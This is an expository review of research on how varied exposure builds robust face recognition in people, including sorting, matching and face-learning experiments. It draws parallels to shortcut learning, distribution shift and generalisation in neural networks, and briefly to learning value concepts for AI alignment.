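# Learning Robust Concepts from Varied Examples: Evidence from Face Recognition and Neural Networks

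## The question and the terms it needs

Face recognition is the ability to tell who someone is by their face. People are very good at it when they know the person. They can recognise a friend across a street, in an old snapshot or in a blurred frame from a security camera. They do much worse with strangers, even when they don't have to remember the face. People who see two clear photographs of a stranger side by side often cannot tell whether both show the same person.

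Jenkins and Kerr (2013), in *Identifiable Images of Bystanders Extracted from Corneal Reflections*, tested face matching with very poor photographs. They enlarged the reflections of bystanders in the eyes of people sitting for portraits, which left about 320 pixels for each face, and asked viewers to compare these with ordinary photographs. Classmates of the bystanders judged 84% of the pairs correctly and strangers 71%, where guessing would give 50%. Viewers also make many errors with strangers' faces when the photographs are good. *Feature-by-feature comparison and holistic processing in unfamiliar face matching* describes a task in which viewers looked for a stranger's face in a line-up of ten. All the pictures dated from one day, with good light and a full view of the face, but viewers still got about 30% of the trials wrong. (The tasks differ, so the two error rates are not directly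 comparable.) Job experience does not seem to help much either. Burton (2024), in *Face Perception*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports that passport officers typically do no better than anyone else. According to his summary, people remember pictures of any face well, but recognise a face across different pictures only if they already know the person.

A leading explanation is that viewers have seen the known face vary. One person looks different from photograph to photograph because of pose, expression, age, hair, lighting and camera, and these differences are called within-identity variability. A familiar face is one that the viewer has seen often enough, in enough conditions, to recognise in new images. Psychologists long treated the variability as a nuisance and removed it by photographing everyone from the front with a neutral expression under even light.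 *Understanding face identification through within-person variability in appearance* (Bindemann and Hole, 2020) describes how researchers began to use ambient images, which are ordinary photographs taken without experimental control, such as those an internet search returns. People who do not know a face tend to sort ambient images of it into several identities.

If variety makes a known face so recognisable, varied training data might similarly help artificial neural networks recognise categories, which they also learn from examples. The idea could extend beyond faces, because any concept has within-concept variation, the differences among instances that share one correct label. For example, a chihuahua and a Great Dane are both dogs, and a tactful refusal and a blunt confession can both be honest.

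### How a network learns a category

A neural network for images takes in a picture as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. It passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed rule to the sums (replacing negative ones with zero, for instance) and passes on the results. The last layer produces one score per category, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A convolutional network, for years the usual design for photographs, applies the same small filters across the whole picture, layer after layer, so it detects a pattern the same way wherever it appears.

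Before training, the network's weights are random and its answers are worthless. The developer supplies a training set of images with their correct labels. For each image, the training program computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with more images many thousands of times. Training includes no definition of a cow, so the network can learn to use any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss.

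A network's representation of a picture is the list of numbers in one of its later layers. Similar inputs should get similar lists. Suppose a face network reduced every photograph to three numbers (real ones use hundreds). Two photographs of one woman, one taken on a beach and the other under office lights, might become (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.2, 0.4), and a photograph of her sister might become (0.3, 0.7, 0.5). Face verification is the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. It can be done by measuring the distance between the two lists and answering "same" if the distance is small enough. Psychologists also use the word "representation" for whatever a mind stores about a face, though they cannot read it directly as a list of numbers.

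### Shortcuts, shifts and adversarial examples

Developers usually set aside a random part of their data as a test set and check the trained network on it. A high score is weaker evidence that the network has learned the right concept than it seems, because a random split gives the test set the same accidental regularities as the training set. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned to classify them by location rather than shape.

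Location was a shortcut feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means, so it fails when conditions change. At least two other rules would also have fitted the training pictures, one based on shape and one on counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the data favoured shape. The network's design also matters, as Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut. In their best-known example from real photographs, grass predicts "cow" because cows mostly stand on grass, and networks fail on a cow at the beach. The usual loss makes this worse, because once a simple cue yields high probabilities on the training images, little loss remains to push the network towards a better one.

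A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. One network learned to detect pneumonia from X-ray scans from several hospitals, then did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used the rate of pneumonia there in its predictions. Shifts vary in size, and *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay on training AI systems, illustrates this with forks. For a network trained on forks with three and five tines, a fork with four is a modest shift. A fork with six is outside the training range on one dimension, and a wooden fork with two tines, photographed from below through a glass table, is far outside it on several.

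People can also make a model fail on purpose. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, while people see no relevant change. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith of the AI company Anthropic gave the example of an image classifier that labels a gorilla a school bus after the right small change to the pixels. Geirhos and colleagues think such failures are at least partly shortcut learning, since the alterations change faint patterns that people cannot see but that do predict the label in ordinary photographs. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples against the model and trains it on them with their correct labels.

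### Number, variety and the dimension that matters

"Train on more diverse data" can mean several things, with different effects on a shortcut. For example, a network might learn to tell cows from cars using photographs of cows in meadows and cars on roads.

| Change to the training set | What the developer adds | Does grass still predict "cow"? |
|---|---|---|
| More examples | Ten thousand further photographs of similar cows in similar meadows | Yes |
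| More varied examples | Calves, bulls and many breeds, from every side and in all weathers, still in meadows | Yes |
| More categories | Sheep, goats and horses in meadows | In part: it separates cows from cars but no longer from sheep |
| Variation along the shortcut's own dimension | Cows on beaches, in barns and on snow, and cars parked on grass | Hardly |

Geirhos and colleagues state that enlarging a dataset by orders of magnitude does not make shortcuts disappear, and that even very large and varied collections contain many of them. Changing the data to block one known shortcut has worked in several cases, but the developer has to know which dimension to vary. Collecting broadly varied examples relies on some of the variety falling on dimensions nobody thought of, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

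The same confusion can arise with face data. A million photographs might show a million people once each, or ten thousand people a hundred times each, and only the second collection contains any within-identity variability. The hundred photographs of one person might all come from a single afternoon or span twenty years. Bindemann and Hole therefore distinguish the quantity of variation from its quality. They add that each face varies partly in its own way, so learning how one person's appearance changes reveals little about how another's does.

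Which feature varies during training can matter even when all the features in question are irrelevant to the task. *Task-Irrelevant Phase but not Contrast Variability Unlocks Generalization in Visual Perceptual Learning* (2025) reports that varying the phase of a pattern (roughly, where its light and dark bands fall) helped a visual skill carry over to a new place in the visual field, while varying the contrast did not. The samples were small, but the result is a reason not to assume that adding any kind of variety will help a learner.

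### Variability in the study of learning

The idea that variety helps learning is much older than its use in machine learning. In *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022) reviewed over 150 studies in many fields, from language and motor skills to face recognition. They found that researchers had kept rediscovering the idea under new names, among them contextual diversity, desirable difficulties and variability of practice. Their main finding was that more variable input usually makes learning harder at first but makes eventual performance more general and robust.

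The review distinguishes four kinds of variability, which Cosmos' *The variation advantage* explains through tennis. Numerosity is the number of different examples, such as the number of spots to which a player practises serving. Heterogeneity is how much the examples differ from one another. Situational diversity is variation in the surroundings, such as a different court or opponent. Scheduling is the order and spacing of practice. *Diversity of narrative context disrupts the early stage of learning* (Hulme, Begum and colleagues, 2023) illustrates situational diversity and heterogeneity more clearly, using dogs. A child who meets the same dalmatian at home, at a friend's house and in the park gets situational diversity, and may learn to recognise that dalmatian anywhere. If the child instead meets dalmatians, chihuahuas and beagles, the examples are heterogeneous, which is better preparation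 for recognising a poodle as a dog.

These four kinds of variability fit the cow problem fairly well. New breeds are heterogeneity and new backgrounds are situational diversity, so a developer who adds only breeds has added the wrong kind. Faces vary in both ways, because age and hair belong to the person while lighting and camera belong to the situation. The list omits the number of categories, though that matters a good deal for networks. No one knows which kind helps most; Raviv said in *The role of variability* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2022) that no one had compared the four directly.

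The institute's summary also gives three possible explanations for the benefit. Variable input may reveal which features matter (colour separates lemons from limes but not cars from trucks). It may represent the world better, including its odd cases. Or it may force learners to reconstruct their memories actively each time. The first two explanations carry over easily to networks. Raviv draws the parallel in a caption that Newswise published, explaining that rotating, recolouring or partly masking a training picture of a fox (data augmentation) slows a network's early learning but improves its later ability to identify foxes. Active reconstruction has no obvious counterpart in ordinary network training, so to the extent that it explains the human benefit, results from people are a poor guide to how machines will learn.

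The general rule also has exceptions. Hulme and colleagues found that adults remembered the meanings of new words less well after meeting them in five unconnected stories than in one continuous story, as one would expect if variety hurts early on. *Applying different levels of practice variability for motor learning: More is not better*, a 2024 study of throwing practice, suggests in its discussion that the right amount of variability depends on the learner.

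### Four claims

The proposal that variety produces robust concepts bundles together four claims. Each could be true while the next is false.

1. Varied exposure makes human face recognition robust. Friends differ from strangers in more than exposure, since people also know their friends' names and histories and have feelings about them. There is a rival account too, which *Identity in the spotlight* (2026) sets beside this one: recognition may depend on sensitivity to the spatial layout of a face. And "robust" has to mean more than a readiness to answer "same person". According to *Search efforts and face recognition* (2024), exposure to a stranger's variability made viewers more accurate in some experiments, while in others it helped them with matching pairs at the price of more errors on pairs of different people, or did nothing.

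2. Varied examples do the same for networks that learn faces or objects. Burton notes that face networks train on millions of photographs from the internet and now beat most people at matching strangers. Such networks have had number, variety and many identities all at once, so their success cannot show which of these was responsible. That takes training sets that differ in one respect only.

3. Varied examples also protect against adversarial examples. This is a harder demand than the second claim. Ordinary variety covers changes that happen to occur in the world, whereas an attacker searches for whichever change works, among the many thousands of numbers that make up a picture. Adversarial training supplies variation of exactly that kind, so its successes do not count as support for ordinary variety.

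4. The benefit carries over to value concepts. A value concept is a model's learned representation of something people care about, such as honesty, harm or quality. Researchers can look for one with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from a network's internal representation. They can also study a reward model, which developers train on human preferences to score outputs and then use to train another model. A photograph has a settled answer to the question of whose face it shows, and whether values are enough like that for the comparison to hold is a dispute of its own. People concerned with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, ask about this claim because a model will face decisions that its training never covered, some with far higher stakes than those it practised on. If more varied examples gave it a sturdier grasp of harm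 or honesty, developers could improve its conduct in those cases without having to foresee each one.

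## How people sort and match photographs of faces

Most of the evidence on known and unknown faces comes from two kinds of task. In a sorting task, viewers group a pack of photographs by person. In a matching task, they decide whether two images show the same person. The images stay in view throughout, so poor memory for a stranger's face cannot explain viewers' errors.

### The card-sorting experiment

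For *Variability in photos of the same face* (2011), Jenkins, White and colleagues collected 20 photographs of each of two Dutch celebrities, both women. They took the first search results that were large enough and showed the face roughly from the front with nothing covering it, then converted the pictures to greyscale and printed them on small cards. Twenty British students who knew neither woman sorted the 40 shuffled cards into piles by identity. The students had no time limit, could make as many piles as they liked, and were not told how many people the photographs showed.

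None of the students sorted the cards into the correct two piles. They made between 3 and 16 piles, with a median of 7.5 and a mode of 9. (The paper gives no mean, so an account that reports an average of 9 has probably used the mode.) Twenty Dutch volunteers who knew both women then sorted the same cards, almost all of them perfectly. They made between 2 and 5 piles, with a median and mode of 2. The cards therefore contained enough information to identify both women, but the British students could not use it.

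Another experiment in the same paper shows how much one face can vary between photographs. Forty British students looked at 400 photographs of 20 Dutch celebrities they did not know, and judged each picture as attractive or not. For any two of the celebrities, Jenkins and colleagues could find a pair of photographs, one of each person, that reversed the students' overall preference.

### Why viewers split more often than they merge

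The British students constantly split photographs of one woman into several piles, but they seldom put the two women in the same pile, averaging less than one such mistake per student. There were about as many chances for one mistake as for the other, since 380 of the possible pairs of cards showed the same woman and 400 showed different women.

Jenkins and colleagues explain the imbalance by noting that any two ambient images differ in many ways, so viewers can more easily find a difference that seems to justify a new pile than a similarity that justifies joining two cards. Everyday life rarely corrects the mistake, because someone who fails to recognise a person they met last week assumes the person is new. People can therefore go on underestimating how much a single face varies.

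Caution could produce the same pattern. A viewer who demands a very close resemblance before joining two cards will end up with many small piles and few mixed ones, whether or not they are good at telling faces apart. The Dutch results suggest that caution is not the whole explanation. If familiarity had merely relaxed the viewers' standard, the Dutch volunteers would have made fewer piles but confused the two women more often, and they too averaged less than one such error. (This check is weaker than it might be, because nobody had chosen the two women for their resemblance, and few viewers may have been tempted to merge them.)

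Knowing the number of people also helps. Andrews and Burton (2013), in *The Role of Within-Person Variability in Forming Stable Face Representations*, gave viewers a similar pack of unfamiliar faces and told half the viewers that it contained two people. The others again made 7.5 piles on average. The viewers who were told the number were more accurate in a later matching test. Both groups had sorted the same pictures, so the difference came from knowing that some pictures that looked different had to show the same person. A neural network gets that information from the correct labels in its training set.

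### Error rates in matching

Familiarity also makes a large difference to matching. *More than a sum of parts* describes a study in which viewers compared face photographs with poor-quality CCTV images. Viewers who personally knew the people shown were right about 90% of the time, while those who did not did significantly worse with the same images.

People matching photographs of strangers get up to 20% of pairs wrong, even when both pictures are high-quality frontal portraits with neutral expressions and even lighting, according to *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*. Choosing from a list is harder. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* reports a test with real passport photographs, in which viewers looked for a person among candidates picked by commercial software. Untrained viewers made errors on over half of the lists, and passport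 officers who checked about 60 such lists a day did no better. Results like these are part of a dispute over whether people are experts with unfamiliar faces.

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested 49 officers at the Sydney passport office in three ways. In the first test, students walked up to the officers' desks with numbered cards. Each number brought up a photograph on the officer's laptop of either that student or a similar-looking one, and the officer had ten seconds to accept or reject it. The conditions were easier than at a real counter, because the photographs were only a few days old and the researchers had to pick each impostor from a small and very mixed group. Officers still accepted 14% of the false photographs and rejected 6% of the valid ones.

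Two years later, officers and a new group of students compared fresh portraits of the same people with the old photographs or with official identity photographs. The officers took much longer to decide and were slightly more accurate in only one of the four conditions. On the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard test that pairs photographs taken with different cameras a few minutes apart, the officers scored 79.2%, compared with a norm of 81.3% for the general population. Some individuals made no errors on a test, while others scored below 70%, where guessing would give 50%. Length of service, which averaged over eight years, did not predict accuracy on any of the three tests.

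This result fits the idea that variability matters. Passport officers see many people, but each only once or a few times, so their work gives them little experience of how any single face varies. But White and colleagues point out that officers rarely learn whether their decisions were right. The officers had also been trained to compare faces feature by feature, an approach that had already failed in an earlier evaluation. We cannot tell from the study which of these explains why experience did not help.

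*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* tested viewers on pairs of photographs, some of which came with a supposed verdict from an automatic system. On the trials without a verdict, viewers did worst with pairs of different people. So viewers do not always lean towards answering "different people", although the sorting task might suggest that they do.

| Task | Errors when the images showed one person | Errors when they showed two people |
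|---|---|---|
| Live applicant and a photograph a few days old (White and colleagues) | 6% | 14% |
| New photograph and a two-year-old or official one (White and colleagues) | 29% | 11% |
| Pairs with no verdict from the system (*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*) | 12–26% | 31–60% |

White and colleagues offer an explanation for the result in the second row. As years pass, an identity photograph looks less like its owner, but not more like an impostor. Varied images of one person therefore encourage splitting, while similar-looking impostors should encourage merging. The card-sorting experiment used very varied images and no deliberate lookalikes, so it probably shows splitting at its most extreme. A fair test of whether someone has learned a face therefore needs both pairs of varied images of the same person and pairs of similar-looking images of different people.

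### Familiarity comes in degrees

Jenkins and colleagues also asked 20 British students to rate 480 photographs of 40 celebrities from 1 to 7 for how good a likeness each was. The celebrity's name was on the screen, and students skipped anyone they did not know. Celebrities known to more of the students got higher ratings from those who knew them (a correlation of 0.95). Jenkins and colleagues conclude that people accept a wider range of images as good likenesses when they know a face better. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and very famous people may have more flattering photographs online.

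In their view, people are familiar with a face over the range of appearances they have experienced. A colleague might recognise someone's adult face but not a childhood photograph, and a school friend might do the reverse. There is a hint of this in the likeness ratings, where photographs with an open-mouthed smile averaged 4.34 and neutral ones 3.87, possibly because celebrities smile in most of the pictures people see of them. British passport rules at the time banned smiling, and photographs that met the rules got lower likeness ratings than those that broke them.

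Familiarity can also last a long time. *Longstanding mental representations of familiar faces* (Laurence, Burton and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1991 study in which Bruck, Cavanagh and Ceci asked people to match yearbook portraits of former classmates to photographs taken 25 years later. The participants had not seen these classmates for at least 17 years, but they matched 49% correctly, compared with 33% for people who had never known them. Knowing the faces helped, but the participants were still far less accurate than the Dutch volunteers, whose sorting was nearly perfect.

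### What changes when a face becomes familiar

Psychologists often describe memory for faces as a "face space", in which each image of a face is a point and similar images lie close together. The lists of numbers inside a face network form a similar space. Familiarity could improve recognition by drawing images of the same person together, pushing different people further apart, or both. Suppose two photographs of the same woman lie 4 units apart on average, and photographs of her and her sister lie 5 units apart. A viewer who judges by distance will often be wrong. If learning reduces the first distance to 2, the two women become easy to tell apart, even though the distance between their photographs is still 5.

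White and colleagues (2022), in *Partitioning natural face image variability emphasises within-identity over between-identity representation*, found more evidence for the role of variation among photographs of the same person than for the role of differences between people, which theories of face recognition traditionally emphasised. They blended many photographs of each person into an average image, then blended those averages into one for each gender. Viewers rated how similar a person's photographs were to that person's average, which measured variation within an identity, and how similar the personal averages were to the gender average, which measured variation between identities. Familiarity changed the within-identity ratings more than the between-identity ratings. "Super-recognisers", who are exceptionally accurate with faces, also differed from typical viewers mostly in their within-identity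 ratings.

Kramer, Jones and Fitousi (2025), in *Face Familiarity and Similarity*, doubted that viewers judge similarity by comparing faces with averages, so they used pairs of ordinary photographs. Their first experiment had 192 participants, about half in Britain and half in the United States, and 150 celebrities, each famous mainly in one of the two countries, so the same pictures could show familiar faces to some viewers and unfamiliar faces to others. Participants rated the similarity of 50 pairs showing one person and 50 pairs showing two people chosen to look alike, on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants always knew from the instructions which kind of pair they were rating. Afterwards they rated how well they had known each celebrity, also from 1 to 7.

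Kramer and colleagues found that each extra point of familiarity raised the similarity of two photographs of the same person by 0.17 points and lowered the similarity of photographs of two different people by 0.05. The first effect was over three times as strong. Across the whole familiarity scale, similarity rose by about 1 point for the same person and fell by about 0.3 for different people. The researchers also checked whether participants might have been giving the answers they thought were wanted. None of 40 additional participants guessed that familiarity would have opposite effects on the two kinds of pair.

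The second experiment created familiarity instead of relying on faces people already knew. Its 157 American participants watched five-minute videos of three British celebrities, compiled from several interviews. They then rated pairs of photographs showing these celebrities and pairs showing three others they had not watched. Pairs showing the same person scored 5.76 after the videos and 5.33 without them, while pairs showing different people scored 2.70 and 3.00. The researchers varied which celebrities each participant learned, so this is better evidence that exposure causes the change. But each participant rated only four pairs and the experiment used only six celebrities, so the result may not hold equally for other faces.

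For the third experiment, Kramer and colleagues built a statistical model. They compressed each photograph to a few hundred numbers, then used the names of the people to find the combinations of numbers that best distinguished one person from another. The model started with 3,949 photographs of 333 people. The researchers then added the actors Ryan Gosling and Ryan Reynolds, increasing the number of training photographs of each from 15 to 90. They measured the distances between photographs of the two men that the model had not trained on. With more training photographs, new pictures of the same actor moved closer together and pictures of the two actors moved further apart, at similar rates.

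In further checks, the finding that new photographs of the same person moved closer together held up better than the finding that different people moved further apart. When the researchers repeated the procedure with the singers Kelly Rowland and Beyoncé, new photographs of each woman moved closer together, but the distance between the two women did not grow. About four-fifths of the people in the training set were white, so the model may have been poorly suited to separating Black faces. The researchers also tracked two other actors, whose number of training photographs stayed fixed. The distance between these two men may have grown slightly as the model learned how Gosling and Reynolds vary, but new photographs of each man came no closer together, which agrees with Bindemann and Hole's point that each face varies partly in its own way.

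The two teams disagree less than it first appears. White and colleagues found only weak evidence that familiarity makes different people look less alike, and Kramer and colleagues found a real but smaller effect in their main experiment. The choice of comparison may explain part of the difference. Kramer and colleagues paired lookalikes, which leaves more room for learning to separate them, whereas White and colleagues compared each person with a gender average.

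### Variety, names and long exposure

None of these comparisons isolates variety as the cause. The Dutch volunteers had seen the two celebrities in many conditions, but they had also seen them for longer and knew their names. Once they recognised a few of the cards, they could work out that the pack held two people, and Andrews and Burton's results suggest that knowing this helps on its own.

What people know and feel about a person may also matter. The entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites evidence from brain recordings that people form a robust visual representation of a new person sooner than a conceptual one, which can take many months. Ambrus, Eick and colleagues (2021) used EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp, to compare kinds of contact. The signal that distinguished familiar from unfamiliar faces was strong after people had met someone in real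 life, weaker after they had watched them extensively on screen, and absent after a brief look at pictures. These kinds of contact differ in duration and personal involvement as well as variety.

The images people have seen of a face may not all contribute equally to their memory of it. Laurence and colleagues taught people the faces of soap opera characters who had aged about 20 years on screen. Some participants saw the characters grow older and others saw them in reverse order, but in both groups the remembered face was closest to the character's oldest appearance. A simple tally of the images each person had seen would not predict this result.

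Even the video experiment leaves several explanations open, because it compared five minutes of exposure with none. The videos gave participants more time with a face and more views of it, along with the person's voice and conversation. Feelings play no part in the statistical model, and names only group the training photographs by person, but each additional photograph of Gosling increased both the number of examples and their variety. Kramer and colleagues call for research that separates variability from quantity. Such research requires experiments in which everyone sees the same number of photographs for the same time and only the variety differs.

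## Teaching people new faces from varied photographs

To separate the effect of variety from everything else that comes with knowing someone, researchers teach volunteers the faces of strangers. They control which photographs each volunteer sees and for how long, then test recognition with new photographs. The strangers are often celebrities from another country, because naturally varied photographs of them are easy to find online.

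### Ninety-six photographs or six

In *Exemplar Variance Supports Robust Learning of Facial Identity*, Murphy, Ipser and colleagues (2015) gave all 50 adults in their experiment the same viewing time. Each participant looked at sixteen screens of 48 photographs, for 48 seconds per screen, and after each one estimated how many people it contained. Every screen showed the same eight people, with six photographs of each. Half of the participants saw new photographs on every screen, so by the end they had seen 96 of each person. The other half saw the same six photographs of each person on all sixteen screens, in changing positions.

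Participants then saw faces one at a time, for one second each, and judged whether each person had appeared on the screens. The test photographs were all new, and Murphy and colleagues had cropped out the hair and the outline of the head, which people tend to rely on to recognize strangers. The group that had seen 96 photographs of each person answered 80.8% correctly and the group that had seen six answered 72.9% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

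The two groups differed reliably only in how well they recognised the learned faces. Participants who had seen 96 photographs recognised these faces 77.9% of the time, compared with 66.0% for the other group. Both groups were about equally good at rejecting people they had not seen (83.7% and 79.9%, a gap that could be due to chance). Being more willing to answer "seen before" cannot explain the first group's gain, because that group would then have accepted more strangers too.

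Number and variety changed together, however, so the result cannot show how much each contributed.

### Ten photographs against ten

Ritchie and Burton (2017), in *Learning faces from variability*, kept the number of photographs per face constant. British participants learned the faces of 20 Australian celebrities by viewing ten photographs of each, for five seconds apiece, under the person's name. For half of the celebrities, the photographs came from an internet search and varied in age, hairstyle, make-up, lighting and camera. For the other half, they were frames from a single interview, in which little changed except pose and expression. Each celebrity appeared in internet photographs for some participants and in interview frames for others, so a few easy faces could not have produced the result.

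In the test, participants read a name, saw a new photograph and decided whether it showed that person. They were more accurate with faces they had learned from internet photographs. The paper reports 20 participants, but its test statistic implies 40 pairs of scores, so the sample size is unclear. In a further experiment, 30 students judged whether pairs of new photographs showed the same person. When they did, students were more accurate with faces they had learned from internet photographs than with faces from the interviews or faces they had never seen. Seeing ten frames of an interview gave them no reliable advantage over never having seen the face. When the photographs showed different people, the kind of learning made no difference.

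People learn so little from ten frames of one interview that the variety of photographs may matter much more than their number. Matthews, Ritchie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Multiple images captured from a single encounter do not promote face learning*, using two experiments with about 70 students each. Every student learned the faces of three women while listening to a story about each. They saw one woman in six photographs from different days, another in six frames of one video, and the third in a single photograph. They then tried to pick out each woman in new photographs, which were taken on other days and mixed with pictures of similar-looking women.

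Matthews and colleagues measured performance with d′, a score that compares how often people accept the right face with how often they accept a wrong one. Guessing gives a score of zero, and a general tendency to say "yes" does not raise the score. The students scored 2.10 after six photographs from different days, 1.39 after six frames from one day and 1.56 after a single photograph. In the second experiment the scores were 2.14, 1.41 and 1.61. In both experiments, six frames from one day were no better than a single photograph.

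When the test included four new frames from the same video, students who had learned from that video recognised almost all of them (3.99 out of 4 on average), while those who had learned from images taken on different days recognised about three. The video group had learned how the woman looked that day, but this did not help them recognise her on other days. The experiments used only three faces, all of white women, but they separate the number of images from their variety more cleanly than Murphy and colleagues did.

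Older studies with controlled photographs also found that the kind of variation matters. Ritchie and Burton describe one by Liu and colleagues, in which people who learned a face from several angles could recognise it under new lighting, but people who learned it under several kinds of lighting did not become very accurate at recognising it from new angles. The cow example in the first section has the same structure.

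Most of these tests took place within minutes of the learning phase, so they don't show whether the benefit lasts. Corpuz and Oriet (2022), in *Within-Person Variability Contributes to More Durable Learning of Faces*, tested people 15 minutes and five days after they had viewed a new face. One group had seen a still image, a second had seen the person from different angles in an unchanging setting, and a third had also seen her hairstyle, make-up, clothing and surroundings change. The participants expected their memory to get worse over time. Changes in appearance and setting led to better recognition than changes in angle and pose alone, and this advantage was almost the same size after five days.

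### Knowing which photographs belong together

In most of these experiments, learners knew from a name or a story which photographs showed the same person. In *Telling faces together*, Andrews, Jenkins and colleagues (2015) used a pack of photographs of two women, like the one in the original card-sorting experiment. Everyone sorted the same photographs, but only some students knew how many people they showed. Those who did not know made 6.8 piles on average. Another 20 students knew that there were two women, and half of them sorted the pack perfectly. Only two made more than two mistakes per woman.

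Students who knew there were two women could not sort one woman's photographs into several piles, so some improvement was guaranteed. But they could still easily have mixed the women up, and they rarely did. The students could therefore group photographs of unfamiliar women correctly once they had a reason to look for what the pictures had in common.

In a second experiment, Andrews and colleagues tested whether this also helps people learn the faces. 18 students sorted the pack without knowing how many women it showed, 18 sorted it knowing there were two, and 18 did no sorting. All of them then took a matching test with new photographs of the same women and of two others. The sorters did not know the test was coming.

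| Group | Accuracy with the women in the pack | Accuracy with two other women |
|---|---|---|
| Knew there were two people | 86% | 76% |
| Did not know the number | 81% | 73% |
| Did no sorting | 75% | 73% |

The students who knew the number did reliably better with the women in the pack than students who had not sorted. The gap between the two groups of sorters, 86% against 81%, was not statistically reliable. Andrews and colleagues call the evidence for it tentative, so it gives only weak support to the advantage that Andrews and Burton had reported in 2013. Looking time does not explain the gap, since both groups took about seven and a half minutes to sort. In *Event-related potentials reveal the development of stable face representations from natural variability*, Andrews, Burton and colleagues again found that people who sorted photographs into two piles were better at matching the faces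 they had seen.

*How does a newly encountered face become familiar?* (Baker, Laurence and Mondloch, 2017) describes an experiment by Menon, White and Kemp in which viewers saw two photographs of one person. The researchers told some viewers that the photographs showed one person and others that they showed two. Viewers who were told the photographs showed one person were better at judging whether a third photograph showed the same person. Everyone saw the same photographs, so what the viewers believed about them must have changed what they learned.

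Participants in Murphy and colleagues' experiment had no such help. Their estimates of the number of people fell over the first eight to ten screens but were still above eight at the end. Among those who had seen 96 photographs of each person, the ones with lower final estimates did better in the recognition test (a correlation of −0.50). Those who had seen six showed no such relationship. This pattern would be expected if varied photographs help mainly when the learner attributes them to the right person, though 25 people is a small group for a correlation. Murphy and colleagues suggest instead that people who saw the same six photographs repeatedly may have relied on hair and head shape, which the test pictures did not show.

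Taken together, these results suggest that variation teaches most when the learner knows, or can work out, which examples belong together.

### Variety or resemblance

A rival explanation of the benefit is that varied photographs are more likely to include one that resembles the test picture. A randomly chosen new photograph of a woman will probably look more like one of ten very different pictures of her than like any of ten frames from one interview. People who learned from varied pictures might then do better without having learned anything more general about her face.

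Ritchie and Burton anticipated this. They repeated their first experiment with new participants, but tested them on new frames from the interviews, which looked very like the interview frames in the learning phase, down to the background. Participants were as accurate with the faces they had learned from varied photographs as with those they had learned from the interviews, though they were faster with the interview faces. If resemblance were the whole explanation, they should have been more accurate with the interview faces. Ritchie and Burton conclude that people who learn from varied photographs can extrapolate well. But resemblance clearly mattered too, because the usual advantage of varied photographs had disappeared.

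Honig, Shoham and Yovel (2022), in *Perceptual similarity modulates effects of learning from variability on face recognition*, argue that how closely a new photograph resembles the studied ones matters more than how varied the studied ones are. They collected 15 photographs of each of ten European celebrities unknown to Israeli students, and had some students rate how alike the photographs of each person looked. Other students then studied either the three most similar photographs of each person or the three most different. For each set, the researchers chose two test photographs, one that closely resembled the studied ones and one that did not.

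One experiment asked 78 students to match new photographs to studied ones. The score combined their answers with their confidence, and ranged from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect result. In another experiment, 82 Americans saw two faces and chose the one they had learned.

| Studied photographs | Test photograph | Matching score | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three very different | Resembled them | 0.78 | 76% |
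| Three very different | Did not resemble them | 0.70 | 62% |
| Three very similar | Resembled them | 0.97 | 88% |
| Three very similar | Did not resemble them | 0.63 | 51% |

Honig and colleagues think that because earlier researchers chose test photographs without measuring resemblance, they had in effect compared the top row with the bottom one, which favours variety. When the test photograph resembled what people had studied, three similar pictures worked better than three varied ones. When it did not, the varied pictures scored higher, although the difference was not reliable in the matching test. Across all the matching pairs that showed the same person, resemblance predicted accuracy very well (a correlation of 0.89), while the variety of the studied pictures predicted it only weakly (0.20).

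The design does not fully separate variety from resemblance. On a resemblance scale from 1 to 6, test photographs that resembled the studied ones averaged 5.31 for the similar sets and 4.54 for the varied sets. The other test photographs averaged 3.18 for the similar sets and 3.67 for the varied sets. Participants who studied similar pictures therefore got both the easiest and the hardest tests, so it is difficult to say what effect variety would have if resemblance were equal. Matthews and colleagues add that three photographs may be too few, since variety can hinder learners at first and help them later.

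The usual advantage of studying varied photographs can reverse when similar photographs look more like the test picture, as an experiment in *Search efforts and face recognition* shows. Its 351 participants studied three photographs of each of four banned people, then played a nightclub bouncer who had to spot them among the guests. Those who had studied similar photographs told the banned people from other guests better than those who had studied varied ones (d′ of 2.28 and 1.97) and raised fewer false alarms. But for three of the four people, the similar photographs also looked more like the test picture. For the fourth, both sets resembled it about equally, and participants who had studied the varied set spotted that person more often. This hints that variety has some effect of its own, but the evidence comes from one face, and the researchers could not check whether false alarms rose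 as well. When 368 students had the chance to spot a supposed missing person in a real building, the variety of the photographs they had seen made no difference.

Even if Honig and colleagues are right, variety remains useful in practice. People rarely know in advance how someone will look next time, and a varied set of pictures covers more of the possibilities. What changes is how far the benefit should reach. A learner that depends on resemblance can fill in the gaps between the examples it has seen, but it will struggle with a case far outside them. Honig and colleagues note that people are very poor at identifying celebrities from childhood photographs, however many adult pictures they have seen. (The next section turns to accounts in which the mind stores something more abstract, such as an average of the face or the ways in which that person varies.)

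### When uniform exposure does as well

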